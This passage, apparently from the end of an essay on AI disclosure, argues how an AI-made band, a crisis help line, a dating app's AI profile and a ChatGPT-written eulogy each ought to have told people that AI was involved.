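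For the listener's sake, the band's inventor should have replaced the false biography with one line saying that AI produced the words, the music and the voice. A streaming service that knows this should show it too. But it should be careful about relying on detection software alone, because if Sienna Rose is a real singer, an AI label would wrong her.

The help-seeker needs to know before she writes that an AI will reply. A label on the reply would come too late, because she would already have described her worst night to a machine. A notice above the message box, such as "An AI will answer you tonight," would be enough if she could also choose to wait for a volunteer.

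The dating app's owners should have labelled the woman's profile as AI before the chat user sent his first message. He might have talked to her anyway, as the widow talks to her app, but probably not with the hope of meeting her. A line in the terms and conditions would not have been enough, since the rest of the app was designed to make him believe she was real.

The friend didn't need to tell everyone at the funeral. She could have rung the mourner the night before and said, "I couldn't find the words, so I used ChatGPT. Is that all right?" If he had said yes, he could not have complained of being misled. If he had said he would rather hear two clumsy sentences of her own, she would still have had time to write them.
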